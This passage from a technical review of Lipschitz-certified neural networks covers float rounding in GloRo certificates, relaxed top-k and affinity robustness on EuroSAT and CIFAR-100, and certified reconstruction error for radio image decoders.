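| EMNIST, 47 classes, 0.3 | 83.6% | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 90.8 s |

The worst-case correction subtracted 0.2 to 3.6 points on five of the networks but 19 points on CIFAR-10. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network and lost only 0.8 points, so network size doesn't explain the difference. The rounding terms grow with the length of the input vector, while Kε grows with the radius. The input length was about 207 times the radius on CIFAR-10 and 35 times on EMNIST. The rounding terms averaged 1.09 times Kε on CIFAR-10 and 0.08 times on EMNIST.

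In float64, the correction removed no certificates in any test, so running the deployed network in that format would avoid losing certificates to the correction. In float16, the certifier accepted no inputs.

Murray also compared the method with GPUPoly, which computes DeepPoly's bounds on a GPU. GPUPoly certified 41.3% of CIFAR-10 when it ignored rounding, though for a smaller set of perturbations. Even a lenient allowance for float32 rounding reduced this to 3.0%. GPUPoly adds an allowance to every multiplication in its analysis, and these allowances accumulate as the network gets deeper and wider.

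Murray's certifier is fast because it runs the main step of Gram iteration in float64 and adds a proven bound on the rounding error. The calculation for the CIFAR-10 network dropped from 19 hours to 19.5 seconds, though part of the speedup came from a newer laptop. Certifying one input takes 2 to 16 milliseconds.

The proofs are more trustworthy than the certifier. Murray developed the proofs with ChatGPT and used Claude Code to write them in Rocq, a proof checker. Rocq has checked all the main results, so mistakes are more likely in the definitions, which Murray audited by hand. The certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python, although its exact-arithmetic part reproduces the outputs of the Dafny certifier. The proofs also assume standard rounding rules. TensorFlow, which GloRo uses, breaks these rules by replacing extremely small float32 numbers with zero, so Murray ran the networks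 through a separate program.

The theory doesn't yet cover the networks with the best published results. It requires activations that act on one value at a time, which excludes MinMax, and residual connections would need an extra error term. The certifier also rejects any network in which a layer's number of inputs times the format's relative rounding error reaches 1. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, which reaches this limit at 256 inputs. Many processors add up 16-bit products in float32, which reduces the error, but Murray leaves this case to future work.

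### Why only the final bound has to be sound

A slightly low estimate of K does little harm during training, because no one relies on a certificate yet. Leino and colleagues therefore accept such estimates, as long as they certify the model with a true upper bound computed after training.

At deployment, K is part of the proof, so an estimate that is probably close isn't enough. The user has to compute an upper bound for every layer once after training, and again after any change to the weights, including conversion to a lower-precision format. Computing these bounds at every training update would be too slow. For the CIFAR-10 network, which had about 157,000 updates over 800 epochs, it would have added 35 days at 19.5 seconds per update.

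### Limits of a sound certificate

A sound certificate covers only one norm and one radius. Raising every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 of its range moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 0.22, beyond the usual radius of 0.14. Small rotations and shifts can move it much further. If an attacker changes an image by no more than the radius ε, a certificate for the altered image still shows that the original would receive the same class. A larger change may produce an image that the network certifies as a different class.

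A certified prediction can also be wrong. In Murray's tests that ignored rounding, the CIFAR-10 network certified 46.1% of the test images, but only 36.0% were both certified and correctly classified, so about 22% of its certified predictions were wrong. The share was 24% on HIGGS and 0.4% on MNIST.

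## GloRo training for top-k predictions and signal reconstruction

Every certificate described so far guarantees that one class keeps the highest logit. This guarantee is stricter than necessary for some images, and it doesn't apply to networks whose output isn't a class. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) changes the ⊥ logit to certify a small set of classes together. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) drops classes and ⊥, and uses the Lipschitz bound to train decoders that rebuild images from radio signals.

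### Images with two plausible labels

EuroSAT is a set of satellite images, each 64 × 64 pixels, in ten classes of land use. Every image has one label, but its contents may fit several. If a road crosses a river, both "highway" and "river" would be correct. A good classifier gives both classes high logits, so the margin between them is small and the single-class certificate fails, even if no small perturbation could make the network predict "forest". To meet the certificate, the network would have to learn a wide margin between two correct classes.

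A standard GloRo network rejected 39% of the highway images in the test set, about twice its rate for all images. Leino and Fredrikson argue that an attacker who can only switch the answer between plausible labels does little harm, so the certificate should rule out switches to implausible labels.

### Relaxed top-k robustness

Let Fᵏ(x) be the set of the k classes with the highest logits at x. A network is top-k robust at x if this set stays the same for every x′ within ε of x, even if the order of the classes within it changes.

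Top-k robustness is sometimes harder to achieve than ordinary robustness. Suppose the logits are 5.0, 2.0 and 1.9, and a perturbation can reduce any margin by up to 1. The first class stays on top, but the second and third may swap places. The certificate therefore holds for k = 1 and fails for k = 2.

Leino and Fredrikson's relaxed version accepts any set size up to a chosen limit N. The network is relaxed top-N robust at x if, for every x′ within ε of x, some k ≤ N satisfies

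Fᵏ(x′) = Fᵏ(x).

With N = 1, this definition is ordinary local robustness, and a larger N only adds ways to satisfy it. The definition lets k differ from one x′ to another, but the construction proves the stronger property that a single k works for the whole ball.

An earlier top-k guarantee protects one class rather than the whole top-k set. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) certifies that the correct class remains among the top k. At a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, certified accuracy was 46.6% for k = 1 and 62.8% for k = 5. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a similar guarantee against attacks that alter one patch of an image, which holds when fewer than k classes could overtake the protected one. Leino and Fredrikson object that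 the correct class is unknown at deployment, so they protect every class in the set.

### The changed ⊥ logit

For each k, the construction compares every class j in the top-k set with every class i outside it:

m_k(x) = min over j in Fᵏ(x) and i outside it of [f_j(x) − f_i(x) − εK_ji].

If m_k(x) is positive, no outside class can overtake any class in the set within the ball. The new ⊥ logit uses the best result over all permitted set sizes:

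f_⊥(x) = max over i of f_i(x) − max over k ≤ N of m_k(x).

The network therefore avoids ⊥ only when at least one m_k(x) is positive. When N = 1, the highest logit cancels and the formula becomes the original ⊥ logit, which is the largest of the rival logits after εK_ji is added to each.

Suppose an image of a road crossing a river has logits of 3.0 for highway, 2.9 for river and 1.0 for forest. Let ε be 0.5 and every margin bound 2, so that each margin can fall by 1. For k = 1, highway leads river by 0.1, so m₁ is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. For k = 2, river has the lower logit of the two classes in the set and leads forest by 1.9, so m₂ is 1.9 − 1 = 0.9. The original ⊥ logit would be 3.9, the largest of the logits. With N = 2, the ⊥ logit is 2.1, which is below the highway logit, so the network certifies the set {highway, river}.

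The relaxation also changes the training gradient. If the label is "highway" and the loss is cross-entropy with the extra output, the derivative of the loss with respect to the river logit is 0.75 with the original ⊥ and 0.20 with the relaxed one. The update still favours highway but pushes river down much less, because the ⊥ term now rewards river's lead over forest.

The new formula needs no extra gradient pass. It uses the same logits and pairwise bounds as before but requires more subtractions per image. With 200 classes and k = 5, there are 5 × 195 = 975 pairs to compare.

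### Affinity robustness

Relaxed top-k robustness accepts any group of classes, including implausible ones such as {highway, forest, sea}. Affinity robustness lets the user list the acceptable groups, called affinity sets. The top-k set must still stay the same, and it must also lie inside one of the affinity sets. The same quantities m_k(x) can certify this property if the maximum includes only those k for which Fᵏ(x) fits in an affinity set.

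The choice of affinity sets determines how much the certificate guarantees. If each set contains one class, the property is ordinary local robustness. If one set contains every class, every input passes and the certificate guarantees nothing.

For EuroSAT, Leino and Fredrikson first gave each class a set made up of that class, highway and river. A second version also let the network group annual and permanent crops. For CIFAR-100, they used the dataset's 20 superclasses, each with five related classes.

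They also applied affinity robustness to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, where the aim is to rule out particular wrong outputs. Their network certified this property in one forward pass, while earlier formal methods took hours even on smaller networks. At a radius of 0.010, its certified accuracy was 74.9%.

### Certified accuracy in 2021

The table shows Leino and Fredrikson's results at the usual radius of 36/255. They averaged ten runs for each setting, except for the standard Tiny-ImageNet result, which they took from the earlier GloRo work. In the relaxed rows, an image counts towards certified accuracy if the correct class is in the certified set. The last column uses similarly relaxed measures, such as top-3 accuracy.

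| Dataset | Guarantee | Certified accuracy | Rejected | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | One class | 74.9% | 20.4% | 86.2% |
| EuroSAT | Relaxed top-3 | 90.8% | 7.3% | 98.7% |
| EuroSAT | Affinity: highway, river | 79.8% | 17.0% | 91.7% |
| EuroSAT | Affinity: highway, river, crops | 81.9% | 15.1% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | One class | 28.1% | 64.0% | 47.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Relaxed top-5 | 36.0% | 56.2% | 70.6% |
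| CIFAR-100 | Affinity: superclasses | 32.3% | 59.9% | 52.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | One class | 21.0% | 63.9% | 34.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Relaxed top-5 | 27.7% | 44.7% | 53.7% |

Relaxed top-k training raised certified accuracy by 6.7 to 15.9 points, although the Tiny-ImageNet gain shrinks to 5.3 points if the baseline is the 22.4% from the original GloRo comparison. The gains reflect both better certification and more lenient scoring, since a set of five classes is more likely than a single class to contain the right one.

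The relaxed networks don't seem to have issued more single-class certificates. On EuroSAT and CIFAR-100, about 80% of the images they certified had one, or roughly 74% and 35% of all test images. The standard networks certified 80% and 36%. Leino and Fredrikson note that the relaxed CIFAR-100 network gave single-class certificates to 5% of the images that the standard network rejected, and suggest that the relaxed objective helps training. But the relaxed network's total was no higher, so it seems to have lost about as many on images that the standard network certified.

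The extra certificates went to the ambiguous images. The relaxed top-3 network certified 72% of the highway images that the standard network had rejected, often with label sets such as highway and residential buildings. Relaxed top-3 training gained 15.9 points on EuroSAT, and the larger affinity collection recovered 7.0 of them, so a few confusions account for almost half of the benefit.

On CIFAR-100, 78% of the images certified by the relaxed network had sets that fit inside one superclass, although training never used the superclasses. This is weak evidence that the network learned the hierarchy, because a set with one class always fits. The benefit of training with the affinity sets is clearer. The network trained for superclasses rejected 59.9% of images, whereas the relaxed network's rejection rate would rise from 56.2% to about 66% if the certificates whose sets did not fit were discarded.

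### A loss without classes

Joint source-channel coding uses one pair of neural networks to send an image by radio. The encoder turns the image into d complex numbers, called symbols, and the radio channel adds noise. The decoder turns the received symbols back into an image. A conventional system compresses the image and protects it against transmission errors in separate steps.

The decoder has no classes, so it has no margin to protect. Its quality depends on the mean squared error (MSE) between the original image x and the reconstruction. Le and colleagues wanted to limit this error for every noise pattern in a stated region. Let s be the transmitted symbols, ŝ the received ones, D the decoder and K its Lipschitz bound. If noise moves the symbols by at most r, the reconstruction moves by at most Kr. For an image with n colour values, the triangle inequality then gives

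√MSE(x, D(ŝ)) ≤ √MSE(x, D(s)) + Kr/√n.

The first term on the right is the error without noise, and the second is the most that noise can add. Le and colleagues put the square of the second term into the loss, up to a constant factor:

loss = MSE(x, D(ŝ)) + λ(Kr)²/(2d).

Le and colleagues call this GloRo training, but unlike the ⊥ term, this penalty is the same for every image and never fades. In place of the margins, the reconstruction error prevents the decoder from collapsing to a constant output. They set λ, which controls the balance between the penalty and the reconstruction error, to 10⁻⁴ because larger values ruined the images and smaller ones left K unchanged.

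### Certified reconstruction error

Le and colleagues trained three decoders on CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned them with the penalty for 20 epochs. Each update used ten rounds of power iteration per weight matrix. The small decoder's Lipschitz bound fell from 41.9 to 6.5 and the large one's from 215.6 to 25.5, mostly in the first five epochs.

The table gives the certified upper limit on the mean absolute error per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after fine-tuning. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, the signal is ten times as strong as the noise, and at 30 dB, a thousand times. The last column gives the loss of image quality as a drop in peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of MSE.

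| Decoder | Symbols | Certified error at 10 dB | Certified error at 30 dB | PSNR lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 32 | 1.23 → 0.53 | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.72 dB |
| Medium | 192 | above 1 → not reported | 0.19 → 0.08 | 1.14 dB |
| Large | 256 | above 1 → 0.85 | above 1 → 0.08 | 2.01 dB |

The large decoder gained most at 30 dB, where its certified limit went from meaningless to useful, but its root-mean-square error was about 26% higher. At 10 dB the certificates are still too weak to be useful, since a decoder that always produced a uniform mid-grey image would have an error of at most 0.5.

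Le and colleagues computed these limits for each image from DeepPoly's linear bounds, not from K. With noise of up to three standard deviations at 30 dB, the formula above would let noise add up to 0.70 to the large decoder's error, even after fine-tuning, while DeepPoly's limit on the total error is 0.08. A low K is therefore a training target that makes the decoder easier to verify, and underestimating K could not invalidate the certificate.

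For the small decoder at 30 dB, fine-tuning lowered image quality without improving the certificate. Le and colleagues attribute this to the noise region, which they say dominates the limit at high signal-to-noise ratios. This is hard to accept, because noise is weakest at those ratios and they elsewhere call it negligible at 30 dB. More likely, most of the 0.10 is error the small decoder makes even without noise. Lowering K cannot reduce that error, and fine-tuning probably increased it.

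Lowering K was also not enough when the receiver misjudged the signal's phase, an error that rotates all the symbols by the same unknown angle. Le and colleagues tested 350 combinations of image, noise level and permitted error on the large decoder, with phase errors of up to 10°. The penalty raised the number they certified from 0 to 19 when they treated the symbols' errors as independent, and from 0 to 192 when they represented the rotation as one shared unknown.

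In a test with two real radios and only ten images, the largest error in 300 transmissions was 0.082, below the highest certified limit of 0.128. The noise region, which extends to three standard deviations, also covers only about a quarter of transmissions to the large decoder. Gaussian noise on a single value stays within that range 99.7% of the time, but the decoder receives 512 values, and all of them must stay within it.

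### Which parts of GloRo depend on classes

The shared calculation of K is the most general part of GloRo. Brau and colleagues state the Lipschitz condition for functions between any two metric spaces, so it applies to an image decoder as well as to logits. In both settings, one calculation per update is enough for the whole batch.

The margin and its pairwise bounds K_ji require outputs that are ranked against each other. Relaxed top-k robustness uses the same bounds to separate a set of classes from the rest, so a single top class isn't necessary.

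The ⊥ output also needs a quantity that varies between inputs. A classifier can compare each input's margin with εK and reject only the inputs whose margin is too small. A decoder's global bound on the change in its output is Kr for every signal with noise radius r. If the user set a limit on that change, the decoder would have to accept all such signals or reject them all. It couldn't use the actual reconstruction error to choose between them either, because the receiver doesn't have the original image.
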